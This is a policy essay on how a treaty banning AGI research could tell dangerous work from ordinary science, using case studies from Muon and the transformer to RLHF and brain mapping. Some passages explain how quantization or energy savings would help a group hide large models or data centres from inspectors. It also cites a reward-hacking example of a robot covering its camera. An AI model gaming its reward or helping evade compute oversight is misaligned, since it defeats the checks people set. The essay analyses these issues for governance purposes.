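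Muon trained the contest's model 1.35 times as fast as AdamW. In a larger test, it brought a model with 1.5 billion weights to the level of OpenAI's largest GPT-2 in ten hours on eight H100 chips, compared with 13.3 hours for AdamW. The ten-hour run used at most about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 3 percent of the threshold at which the MIRI draft requires approval.

### Moonshot AI's tests

Jordan did not know whether Muon would work for much larger models. In February 2025, four months after the contest record, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues) reported tests at Moonshot AI. At first, Muon's advantage shrank as the team trained larger models on more text, because some weights kept growing until the computer could no longer store them precisely.

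They added weight decay to Muon, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and was already a standard part of AdamW. They also rescaled each adjustment according to the shape of its matrix, so that developers could switch to Muon without searching for new settings. To test weight decay, they trained a model with 800 million weights three times, using AdamW, the original Muon, and Muon with weight decay. Each run used 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The three runs together took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, by a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

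They then compared Muon with a carefully tuned AdamW on five models with 399 million to 1.5 billion weights. Muon needed about 52 percent of the computing to reach the same error. They also trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and compared an early version with a matching model trained with AdamW instead of Muon. Moonlight scored 37.2 against 29.3 on a programming test and 19.8 against 16.1 on a mathematics test. The two were almost equal on a broad test of knowledge, and the AdamW model did better on one reasoning test.

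*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), an independent Stanford study, found a much smaller advantage after tuning Muon, AdamW and nine other rules separately. Muon and similar methods were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. It also showed that many earlier claims relied on comparisons with a badly tuned competitor. Changing a single setting in a popular AdamW recipe could double its speed.

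The two studies are not directly comparable. Moonshot used about 20 tokens per weight in its scaling tests, whereas the 1.1 figure comes from models trained on eight times as much text for their size. Later results are mixed. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW in runs of up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, and its advantage grew when each step used more text. But Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough training text, models trained with AdamW outperform those trained with Muon after fine-tuning, the extra training that prepares a model for a particular use. Developers have adopted Muon anyway. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now includes it and offers Moonshot's adjustment as an option.

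### Where each position would intervene

The computing figures here use the same rule of thumb, except the one for Jordan's test, which is an upper limit based on the chips and time used. Kimi K2, Moonshot's trillion-weight model, uses 32 billion weights for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with a variant of Muon.

| Step | Date | Computing (FLOP) | Rule that would stop or check it |
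|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz's iteration | 1933 | none | ban on general fields |
| Orthogonalizing version | from 1970 | none | ban on general fields |
| Muon, larger test | 2024 | up to 3 × 10²⁰ | restricted topics |
| Moonshot's weight decay test | 2025 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | restricted topics |
| Moonlight | 2025 | 8 × 10²² | MIRI's approval rule |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 3 × 10²⁴ | MIRI's limit on training |

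Supporters of free research would intervene only at the bottom of the table. Kimi K2 would be illegal under the MIRI threshold but legal under the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A ban based on intent would probably not cover the contest either, since its participants were trying to train a small model quickly.

A short list of topics would apply to Muon itself only if the saving were "dramatic", the word in Article VIII. Moonshot's figure amounts to a saving of 48 percent, while a model that trains 1.1 times as fast saves about 9 percent. An agency would have had to choose between two serious studies, and its choice could have determined whether Jordan's code was legal, but neither study was available in October 2024.

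Muon depended on two later steps that a government could have restricted. Sceptics who think that no line can be drawn would point to the top of the table. To stop useful mathematics at its source, a ban would have had to restrict numerical linear algebra in 1970, or even in 1933, before anyone had built a stored-program electronic computer, and no official could have known which matrix papers to stop. This is a strong argument against banning the general field, but not against restricting the later steps.

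### Automatic differentiation

Automatic differentiation is a method for calculating how a program's output changes with each of its inputs. In the version that matters most for AI, the computer runs the program once, records each step, and then goes through the steps in reverse to calculate each input's effect.

In his 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki, Seppo Linnainmaa described this reverse method as a way to study how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised its use in neural networks, where researchers call it backpropagation. Others had independently discovered versions of it, some for planning flight paths.

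A computer that changed a billion weights one at a time to find the effect of each would have to run the model about a billion times. The reverse method finds all the effects with roughly the work of three runs, one forward and about two backward. In 1983 Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved that, for a broad class of calculations, finding all the effects takes at most a small fixed multiple of the work of the original calculation, however many inputs there are.

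A ban that stopped research on backpropagation in 1970 would have blocked modern AI. But Linnainmaa was studying rounding errors, so a list of AI topics would not have covered his work in 1970, and the networks of 1986 were too small to reach a computing threshold. An agency would have needed to object to backpropagation itself, years before the computers existed to make it powerful.

### Diffusion models

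Diffusion models, which most image generators use, came from statistical physics. When a drop of ink spreads through water, its shape gradually disappears. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues did the same to images by adding random noise in small steps until nothing recognisable remained. They then trained a neural network to reverse each step, so that it could produce a new image from pure noise. Their mathematics drew on research on systems far from equilibrium, including a result the physicist Christopher Jarzynski had published in 1997.

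Early diffusion models produced crude images. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel simplified the training and scored 3.17 on a standard set of small photographs, where a closely related method had scored 25.3 a year earlier. The score measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Public image generators based on diffusion followed in 2022.

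Diffusion is hard to classify under a ban because its uses have changed. For several years it looked like an application-specific method for images, which the MIRI draft would leave unrestricted. Biologists then used it to design proteins, and by 2025 several teams had trained diffusion models that generate text. A method for building general-purpose text models is much closer to what Article VIII restricts, but by then the central idea had been public for a decade.

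### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind program that searches for better algorithms. Language models propose changes to code, another program scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve works only on problems whose solutions a computer can score automatically, but these include many in mathematics and AI engineering.

The best-known result in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is a new method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The school method needs 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and a method that Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers, which include the square roots of negative numbers.

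Google sped up its AI training with a separate search for better ways to divide large multiplications into pieces that suit the chips, not with that algorithm. The search left the mathematics unchanged. According to Novikov and colleagues, it made a multiplication program used in training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. It also reduced the time needed to tune such programs from several months to days.

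Researchers have kept using AlphaEvolve both for pure mathematics and to speed up AI training. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) studies how quickly the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. Each version of the search program ran for about five hours on a single chip. Nobody uses the algorithms behind such records in practice, because they would save work only on impossibly large matrices. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the tool to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. This is the company's own figure, and no outsider seems to have checked it.

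An agency enforcing a ban could treat the 1 percent saving as too small to matter. The change from months to days is more troubling, because each adaptation then takes less work. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced limited access to the tool for Google Cloud customers, and Google made it generally available in July 2026. Under a ban, a government might leave the mathematics unrestricted but require Google to refuse requests to improve the training of general-purpose models.

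### Whether a ban can act when someone adapts the result

On one reading of these cases, a general result does no harm until someone adapts it to AI and tests it on large models, so a ban could restrict the adaptation and leave the mathematics alone. On the other reading, adaptation takes so little time and so few resources that a ban cannot work once the result is public.

More than fifty years passed between the orthogonalizing iteration of 1970 and Muon, and sixteen between Linnainmaa's thesis and the paper that popularised backpropagation. These delays seem to favour the first reading, but a few famous successes can't settle the question, since they leave out both the many theorems that never helped AI and the ones that engineers used at once. No study seems to have measured how often AI papers draw on mathematics and statistics, or how long the transfer usually takes.

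The long delays are also poor evidence of how hard the adaptation was, because for most of those fifty years nobody was trying to train large language models. Once someone had seen the connection, the adaptation took weeks. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse recommended the Newton-Schulz iteration for training neural networks in September 2024, and Muon set its contest record in the middle of October.

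Others had tried similar ideas without success. In 2015 a team led by David Carlson orthogonalized the adjustments to neural networks, but used a slower method and no running average. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried a similar approach in 2022, but a well-tuned ordinary method outperformed it. Someone who had read every relevant theorem could still have missed the combination that worked.

Public testing also helps researchers check claims about new training rules. Wen and colleagues list claims that such rules are between 1.4 and 3 times as fast as AdamW, but in their own tests none was more than 1.4 times as fast. A secret team working under a ban would have to sort through such claims without published comparisons, and might copy a method that worked only in its original setting. According to *Dion3* (2026), Moonshot succeeded with Muon partly because its software happened to store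 data in a way that suited the method, and because most of the matrices in its models were small. Newer versions of the software no longer store data that way.

This favours restricting adaptation, but an agency could not do it by counting chips. The Stanford study used hardware roughly equivalent to twelve H100s, and the MIRI draft allows sixteen outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at full speed could repeat all three runs of Moonshot's weight decay test in about 25 hours. The agency would have to restrict the research itself. It could at least focus on companies, because they produced most of the innovations that Barnett studied.

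A rule on adaptation is hardest to apply when the mathematics and the adaptation appear in the same paper. *The Polar Express*, a paper in numerical analysis, works out which sequence of formulas orthogonalizes a matrix most efficiently and applies the result to the Muon optimizer. A government could let the mathematicians publish the formulas but not the tests on language models. That would not hide much, because any engineer who used Muon would know where to put the formulas, but it could deny engineers reliable evidence that the formulas helped.

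The line is much easier to draw for older results and for work like the bridge mathematician's. A ban could begin when someone designs or tests a method for training general-purpose models. Some mathematicians would have to avoid that step, and people who broke the law could still use some of the relevant theorems. The evidence suggests that such a rule would slow AI research without stopping it, and that its effect would weaken as tools like AlphaEvolve made adaptation easier.

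### What a ban on the fields would cost

Governments have tried to control branches of mathematics before, notably in cryptography, but optimization and linear algebra have far more everyday uses. Aircraft navigation systems store a small matrix recording which way the plane is pointing. Rounding errors gradually distort it, and engineers have used iterations like Newton-Schulz to correct it. *Iterative Refinement of Schur decompositions* (2022) uses Newton-Schulz to improve the accuracy of a standard matrix calculation that engineers need to check whether a control system is stable.

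Weather forecasters work backward through their models, much as AI engineers do with backpropagation, to find the starting conditions that best fit the latest observations. Hospitals use optimization and statistics to reconstruct magnetic resonance images from fewer measurements, so patients spend less time in the scanner. In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had improved an AI model for planning the flow of electricity through power grids, raising the share of problems for which it found workable solutions from 14 percent to more than 88 percent.

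## Ordinary machine learning and AI safety research

A ban that exempted mathematics but covered designing or testing methods for training AI would still affect much of everyday machine learning. Most engineers who design such methods want to translate documents, find cells in microscope images or fit a model on a phone, and some want to make AI safer. A few of their results later made general-purpose models much stronger. Exempting harmless research would work only if examiners could identify such results in advance.

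### The transformer as a translation program

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a better way to translate. Most leading translation programs were then recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. Each step depends on the previous one, so developers could not make full use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once.

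The transformer has no running summary. For each word, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every word's key, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses those shares to take a weighted average of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query, and softmax turns scores into shares. In the sentence "The storm closed the bridge because it was unsafe", if "it" scored 2 with "bridge" and 0 with "storm", and those were the only two words scored, "bridge" would get 88 percent of the weight and "storm" 12 percent. During training, the chips can do this calculation for every word at the same time.

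The team tested the design on translation from English into German and French. The larger of its two models set records in both languages. Training the model for French took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a fifth of the computation used to train the best earlier single model. The team also trained a transformer to mark the grammatical structure of English sentences. With little adjustment, it scored close to the best programs built for that task.

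In June 2017, an examiner applying the MIRI draft's exemption for specific applications would probably have allowed the transformer, since translation is a single application and nobody yet had a general-purpose language model to improve. The paper did contain some warning signs: the design replaced the main component of most language networks, it had worked on a second task, and the team planned to try it on images, audio and video.

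But other translation research showed similar warning signs. ByteNet and ConvS2S, two rival designs in the transformer paper's comparison, had also replaced recurrence with a general way of handling sequences. Neither became the basis of today's language models, but an examiner cautious enough to stop the transformer would probably have stopped them too.

In 2018 OpenAI trained the first GPT, a transformer, on thousands of books and adapted it to several language tasks. After that, an examiner could reasonably have restricted research on better transformers while still letting a translation company use the existing design. By then the original transformer paper and its code had been public for a year, so the restriction could have stopped only later improvements.

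### Cell images and chess

*U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) describes a network that labels every pixel in a microscope image for biologists, for example as cell or background. The first half of the network shrinks the image in steps to take in the wider context, and the second half enlarges it again. At each size, the network copies fine detail from the first half to the second, which keeps the outlines sharp.

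Labelled medical images are scarce, so the U-Net team stretched and bent the ones it had to make more training examples. In one of three tests, U-Net had only 20 partly labelled training images, yet its outlines overlapped 77.5 percent with those drawn by people, compared with 46 percent for the runner-up. Training took ten hours on one graphics card, or at most about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The MIRI draft requires approval starting at 50,000 times that amount.

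Ronneberger and colleagues were "sure" that U-Net would suit many more tasks. The 2020 survey *Image Segmentation Using Deep Learning* notes that engineers were already using it outside medicine, for example to find roads. The simplified diffusion model of 2020 used a U-Net to remove noise, as did several later image generators.

Even so, exempting U-Net in 2015 would have been sensible. It spread to many uses, but nearly all involved images or similar grids of data, and it did not become a basis for systems that can reason or do research. If an examiner had treated every method with many uses as a step towards AGI, biologists would have lost a good tool for little gain in safety.

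Some designs stay closer to their original purpose. In 2018 the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu published NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions in shogi, a relative of chess. Most moves change only one or two pieces, so a program can update part of the network's calculation instead of starting again. Stockfish, a leading chess program, adopted NNUE in 2020, but the design has found little use outside board games.

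An examiner could have predicted this, because NNUE is fast only where each step changes very little of the input. The transformer's speed did not depend on anything specific to translation. An examiner who asked whether a method relies on a special feature of its task would therefore have cleared NNUE and flagged the transformer in 2017, but would also have flagged ByteNet, ConvS2S and many other designs that led to little.

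### Smaller models and lower energy use

Engineers compress models so that a phone can run them without sending private messages to a data centre. A common method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, though the smaller version is usually somewhat less accurate.

The same method would help a group trying to avoid inspectors. The sixteen H100 chips that the MIRI draft allows outside a monitored site have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with a trillion weights, the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2, needs 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and would not fit. At 4 bits it needs 500 gigabytes, so the chips could hold two copies.

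Article VIII of the MIRI draft lists training methods, and lowering the precision of a finished model's numbers only makes the model cheaper to run. But training and running a model overlap more than they used to. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer's program rewards the good ones, so much of the training consists of running the model. Lower precision can also speed up training directly, and DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy calculations in training DeepSeek-V3. If engineers round the updates that distant groups of chips exchange, the chips can use slower connections, which makes decentralized training easier.

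Energy-saving research creates a smaller problem for a ban. Suppose a hospital's engineer finds a way to run the same calculations with half the electricity. A training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would still exceed the MIRI limit, which is set in operations, not electricity. But the run would cost less, and a secret data centre would be harder to detect from its power use.

An agency could let engineers shrink finished models to run on phones, but require review when they use the same methods in training or to link distant chips. This would preserve most of the methods' everyday benefit. Anyone could still learn the methods from the phone engineers' papers, so the agency would have to rely on inspecting how companies train models.

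### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning needs a rule for what to reward, and such rules are hard to write. A robot that earns points whenever its camera sees no dirt might learn to cover the camera. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way for people to show a program what they want. Concerns about misalignment partly motivated the work.

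In their method, a person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the program then trains to earn the reward it predicts. The reward model gives each clip a total score, r, and the chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B is:

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 73 percent. If the person keeps picking B, training changes the scores until the prediction matches those choices. With half an hour to five hours of human judgements, programs learned most of a set of video games and simulated robot tasks. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the team saw no obvious way to write a reward rule.

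The paper's introduction gives the safety motive, but it also states that progress on this problem "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly". An examiner who read it in 2017 would have known that the research might also advance machine learning in general.

OpenAI later used the method to make GPT-3 follow written instructions, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) presented as progress on alignment. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By that measure, a safety method helped users as much as a hundredfold increase in size. But people were judging only how well the answers met their requests, and the training did not make the small model contain all the information in the large one.

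OpenAI also used human feedback to train ChatGPT, and safety researchers still disagree about how much the method sped up AI. In the comments on the Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that human feedback had made ChatGPT commercially viable and so drawn billions of dollars into AI. A defender replied that imitating good conversations would have worked almost as well and that others would have developed the method anyway. The defender guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen. These informal estimates cover the effect of only one product and leave out whatever later developers built on the method.

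### Interpretability

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Safety researchers hope to use it to detect when a model is deceiving its users or hiding an ability. But understanding how a network works may also help people build a better one.

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will follow it again. Later that year a team led from Stanford wanted an alternative to attention that needed less computation. The team used exercises based on this kind of copying to find out what existing alternatives lacked, then designed a network that could do the exercises. An examiner reading the Anthropic paper would have seen an attempt to understand existing models and no new training method.

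### Exempting safety research

The best reason to exempt safety research is that a halt may never end without that research. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their proposed halt, including that the alignment field has been solving problems for years. But their Article VIII contains no exemption for safety research, so researchers would have to argue that their work falls outside its general wording.

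A halt should also give safety researchers more time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a new one replaces it. A ban that also stopped safety research would lose much of that benefit.

Some safety methods seem to add little capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to a model's training data to improve its alignment, without any new algorithm or network design. The change had a marginal effect on general capabilities. An agency could check such a claim by training two small models, one with the added text and one without, and comparing their scores.

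The main argument against exempting all safety research is that companies would give that label to ordinary product research. To study how easily this could happen, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve ability tests into one score, then checked how closely the models' ranking on safety tests matched their ranking on that score. For MT-Bench, a test of how well a model's answers suit human preferences, the correlation was 78.7 percent, higher than the 67.5 percent average between pairs of ordinary ability tests. A company could therefore raise its MT-Bench score, and claim progress on alignment, simply by training a larger model.

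Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which safety tests would be independent of general ability. They recommend reporting every new test's correlation with general ability. This would help an agency spot misleading claims, but it would not show whether a particular method makes models more capable. For that, the agency would need to compare the same model with and without the method.

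Safety research can also be misused in ways unrelated to AGI. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the training that makes a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb can also make it refuse to discuss a massacre. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. *The other side of AI safety* (2026), an article from the two researchers' university, LMU Munich, describes a filter that screened the Chinese model Yi-large's answers for critical content as the model generated them.

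Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because they think it is necessary to prevent serious harm. Censorship is a good reason to audit models and protect competition between developers, but a poor reason to restrict research under a ban on AGI, because the ban would then cover harms its supporters never meant it to address.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises a concern closer to the purpose of a ban. It argues that some alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a model that reliably follows its owner's wishes will do so even if the owner is a terrorist. It proposes that papers on alignment techniques include a short assessment of this risk. An agency could easily ask for a similar statement about capabilities, though researchers have an interest in describing their own work as safe.

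A practical compromise would be to put doubtful safety projects in the MIRI draft's controlled tier. The draft already provides for American and Chinese auditors inside organizations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. Work that only tests existing models for dangerous behaviour could stay unrestricted. But a small university group might find the auditors too burdensome and choose another subject, and losing many such groups would slow the alignment research needed to end the halt.

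### Withholding results

Researchers can also keep risky results to themselves. In November 2018 MIRI, then mainly a research institute, announced that it would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them. It feared that its attempts to understand AI more deeply might also help people build it. In 2020 its leaders said that this private research had largely failed, and the institute later turned mainly to policy and public communication.

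Outsiders cannot judge whether the secrecy prevented any harm, since they never saw the results. The secrecy also kept them from correcting mistakes or building on the parts that worked. Anthropic later chose a more selective policy, saying in 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities work, while continuing to publish interpretability research. It published the induction heads paper under that policy, so the Stanford team could use it.

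### Tests for general and narrow research

An agency could examine the range of tasks a method handles, how well it transfers to new ones, whether it helps larger models at least as much as small ones, and whether the system learns from broad or specialized data. The table gives rough verdicts on these tests, based only on what an examiner could have known at publication. An entry of "General" counts in favour of restriction.

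| Research | Range of tasks | Transfer | Scale | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | narrow | general | unclear | narrow |
| U-Net | narrow | unclear | unclear | narrow |
| NNUE | narrow | narrow | narrow | narrow |
| Compressing language models for phones | general | general | general | general |
| Human feedback | general | general | unclear | narrow |
| Induction heads | general | unclear | unclear | general |

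NNUE passes every test, but the phone engineers' work, which has the most obvious everyday use, does badly on all of them. An agency that applied the tests mechanically would restrict phone software and might permit the transformer.

Training data is the easiest criterion to check, because the MIRI draft already requires developers to show inspectors all the data for any run above 10²² FLOP. It is also a good test for finished systems, since a network trained only on chest scans will not learn to write software. Training data is a poor test for methods, because another developer can use the same method with different data. The first transformers learned from pairs of translated sentences, while GPT, also a transformer, learned from books.

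The range of tasks is easy to manipulate, since a company could publish results on one task and keep the others private. Scale is harder to fake, but the examiner might have to approve a large training run to measure it. A series of small runs would be safer and might reveal a trend, as one did when Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with the older LSTM design.

The transformer's ability to transfer to other tasks would have been the best warning about it, but the only sure way to test for transfer is to try the method on something new. If an agency had trained the translation program on ordinary books in 2017 to see what else it could do, it would have been building an early version of GPT.

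Safety research needs a different test, because a method for controlling general-purpose models will work on many tasks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests a possible one. Ordinary AI research tries to show what a system can do, usually on average, whereas alignment research has to show that nobody can make a system do certain things, even in the worst case. An examiner could ask which of these a project's experiments are designed to show. A search for prompts that make a model help with a weapon would count as safety research, but teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip would not, whatever the motive. The induction heads paper fits neither description, so the examiner would still have to guess how other researchers might use it.

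## Neuroscience and brain-inspired AI

The human brain is the only system that everyone agrees has general intelligence. If neuroscientists worked out how it learns, engineers might be able to use that knowledge to build AGI, perhaps with far less computing power than today's models need. Exempting neuroscience from a ban could leave this route open, but including it would restrict research on dementia, epilepsy and paralysis.

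The ban's effect on this field depends on which of three kinds of work it covers. Clinical and basic neuroscience ranges from drug trials to recording the neurons of a mouse in a maze. Connectomics maps the connections between neurons. Brain-inspired AI turns a mechanism from the brain into an algorithm for computers. One laboratory may do all three, but only brain-inspired AI produces something a company could train.

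### What AI took from the study of the brain

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a simple logical switch, and in the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt turned the idea into a machine that could learn. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found that some cells in a cat's visual system respond to simple features such as edges, and that others seem to combine these into more complex ones. Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network modeled on this arrangement in 1980, and Yann LeCun later trained similar networks to read handwriting. U-Net, the program that outlines cells, descends from these networks.

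Ideas about reward travelled in both directions. Psychologists knew that animals learn most when a reward surprises them. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a training rule based on the size of the surprise, δ:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the future reward the program expects from a situation, r is the reward it has just received, and γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program raises its estimate for the current situation if δ is positive and lowers it if δ is negative.

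In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that got juice after a signal. If the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1, an untrained monkey expects nothing, so δ is 1 when the juice arrives, and the neurons fired then. A trained monkey expects the juice once it gets the signal, so δ is 1 at the signal and 0 when the juice arrives, and the neurons fired at the signal instead. When the juice didn't come, δ was −1 and the neurons fired less than usual.

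At least twice, AI researchers developed a learning algorithm before anyone recognised it in the brain. In the second case, they found in 2017 that some programs learn better if they predict the full distribution of possible rewards, not just the average. In 2020, a team from DeepMind and Harvard reported signs of this in the dopamine neurons of mice. A ban on dopamine research would not have prevented either advance in AI.

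### Whether AI still needs neuroscience

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who cofounded DeepMind, argued with three colleagues in 2017 that brain research could suggest new algorithms and show which existing ones were promising. In 2023 Anthony Zador and colleagues called for more investment in "NeuroAI" and proposed comparing AI systems with animals on their ability to move and act in the world.

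Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) renewed the case for brain-inspired AI in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which followed a workshop of about seventy people. They think today's AI copes badly with the physical world, stops learning once training ends, and uses too much energy and data. They propose remedies based on the brain, such as a fast memory for single events that gradually trains a slower one. They want new designs ready "whether the current paradigm plateaus in three years or in fifteen". If they succeed, their work could produce the new AI paradigm that the MIRI draft is meant to guard against.

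Ankit Patel, a neuroscientist who also works on machine learning, gave the opposing view in a 2023 talk, *Neuroscience → AI*. He said that AI had "largely decoupled" from neuroscience because building intelligence mostly takes more data and computing, not a deep understanding of it. Patel had worked on MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a project to map a piece of mouse cortex, and he asked why it had not done more for AI. His complaint was about costly experiments, not ideas from neuroscience, which he said engineers can test cheaply on a computer.

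Language models mostly support Patel's view. Zador and colleagues link the transformer's attention mechanism to the way the cortex selects what to process, but the transformer's designers argued for it on translation scores and speed. Some ideas now pass from AI to neuroscience instead. *From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025) suggests that neuroscientists should check whether the principles behind generative AI also operate in the brain. A contributor to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), an earlier workshop report with the same title, treats language models as a substitute for laboratory animals in the study of language.

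Citation studies measure how AI spreads within neuroscience, so they don't settle the dispute. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) found that AI research in neuroscience regularly cites computer science, physics and statistics, and that the influence of core neuroscience on it has declined since the 1970s. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) found that AI-related papers spread less widely across neuroscience than other papers do. A count of neuroscience citations in recent AI papers would be more useful, but none seems to exist. Even that count would show only how much AI has drawn on neuroscience so far, and those drafting a ban also have to consider what neuroscience might contribute next.

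### The brain as evidence that less data is enough

The strongest reason to expect brain research to advance AI further is that the brain learns from so little data. Scher and colleagues point out that modern AI is much less data-efficient than people, which suggests that far better algorithms remain to be found. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child meets up to about 100 million words by age 13. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on about 150,000 times as many tokens.

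If a model that used as many weights per token as Kimi K2 could learn equally well from 100 million tokens, training it would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored site, could do that in twenty minutes.

But an algorithm that needs less data may need much more computing per word. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain's abilities. Thirteen years at that rate come to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which the MIRI draft would allow only with approval. Sixteen H100s could do that much computing in about ten months. Carlsmith's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way, so the brain is much better evidence that learning can take little data than that it can take little computing.

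Evolution also gives a child a head start. Zador and colleagues compare evolution to many rounds of training that shaped the brain's layout before birth. But the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, while Kimi K2's weights take up 500 gigabytes even when compressed, so evolution could have passed on a good learning procedure and some instincts, but not a finished network. Children also see, touch and move things, so a count of words understates their experience.

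Neuroscientists may not be the ones to find the better algorithm. BabyLM's winning models in 2023 and 2024 were modified transformers, and engineers might close much of the gap without learning anything new about the brain.

### Which brain research Byrnes considers dangerous

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes the danger from brain-like AI seriously but supports connectomics. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* covers why he thinks brain-inspired methods may be the most plausible route to AGI.

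Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The cortex and a few other regions run large-scale learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply drives such as hunger and, he believes, the social instincts behind compassion. He wants researchers to understand the steering part first and the cortex as late as possible, because otherwise people could have an algorithm capable of AGI without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

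A wiring map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has already learned, like a copy of an AI model's weights without the program that trained them. Byrnes therefore expects better maps to help only slightly with understanding the cortex's learning algorithm, but much more with understanding the steering regions, which contain hundreds of small, specialised circuits. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Marblestone and Payne, similarly argues that existing maps of mammalian cortex omit the deep structures that could guide the design of better reward functions. Marblestone and Payne both work on brain-mapping technology, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

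Byrnes's argument is weaker when researchers combine a brain map with recordings of the same neurons' activity. If they knew which connections changed as an animal learned, they might be able to infer the learning rule. The news article *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo* describes a study of learning that combined a partial map of an elephantfish's hindbrain with functional data.

Byrnes also likes the idea of whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain, because people would have a fair idea of what they were getting. But he thinks that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could build another kind of brain-like AGI sooner. The forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes such research, but says connectomics may be helpful if it doesn't try to reverse-engineer the brain's learning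 algorithm.

In 2023 Byrnes expected language models to level off before they could transform the world. They have improved a great deal since. If they reach AGI before brain-inspired AI does, the order in which scientists study the brain will matter much less.

### How far brain mapping has come

| Brain or sample | Neurons | Connections | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 7,000 | 1986 |
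| Female fruit fly, brain | about 140,000 | about 50 million | 2024 |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,000 | about 125 million | 2026 |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of cortex | over 200,000 | 523 million | 2025 |
| Mouse, whole brain | about 70 million | unknown | none |
| Human, whole brain | about 86 billion | unknown | none |

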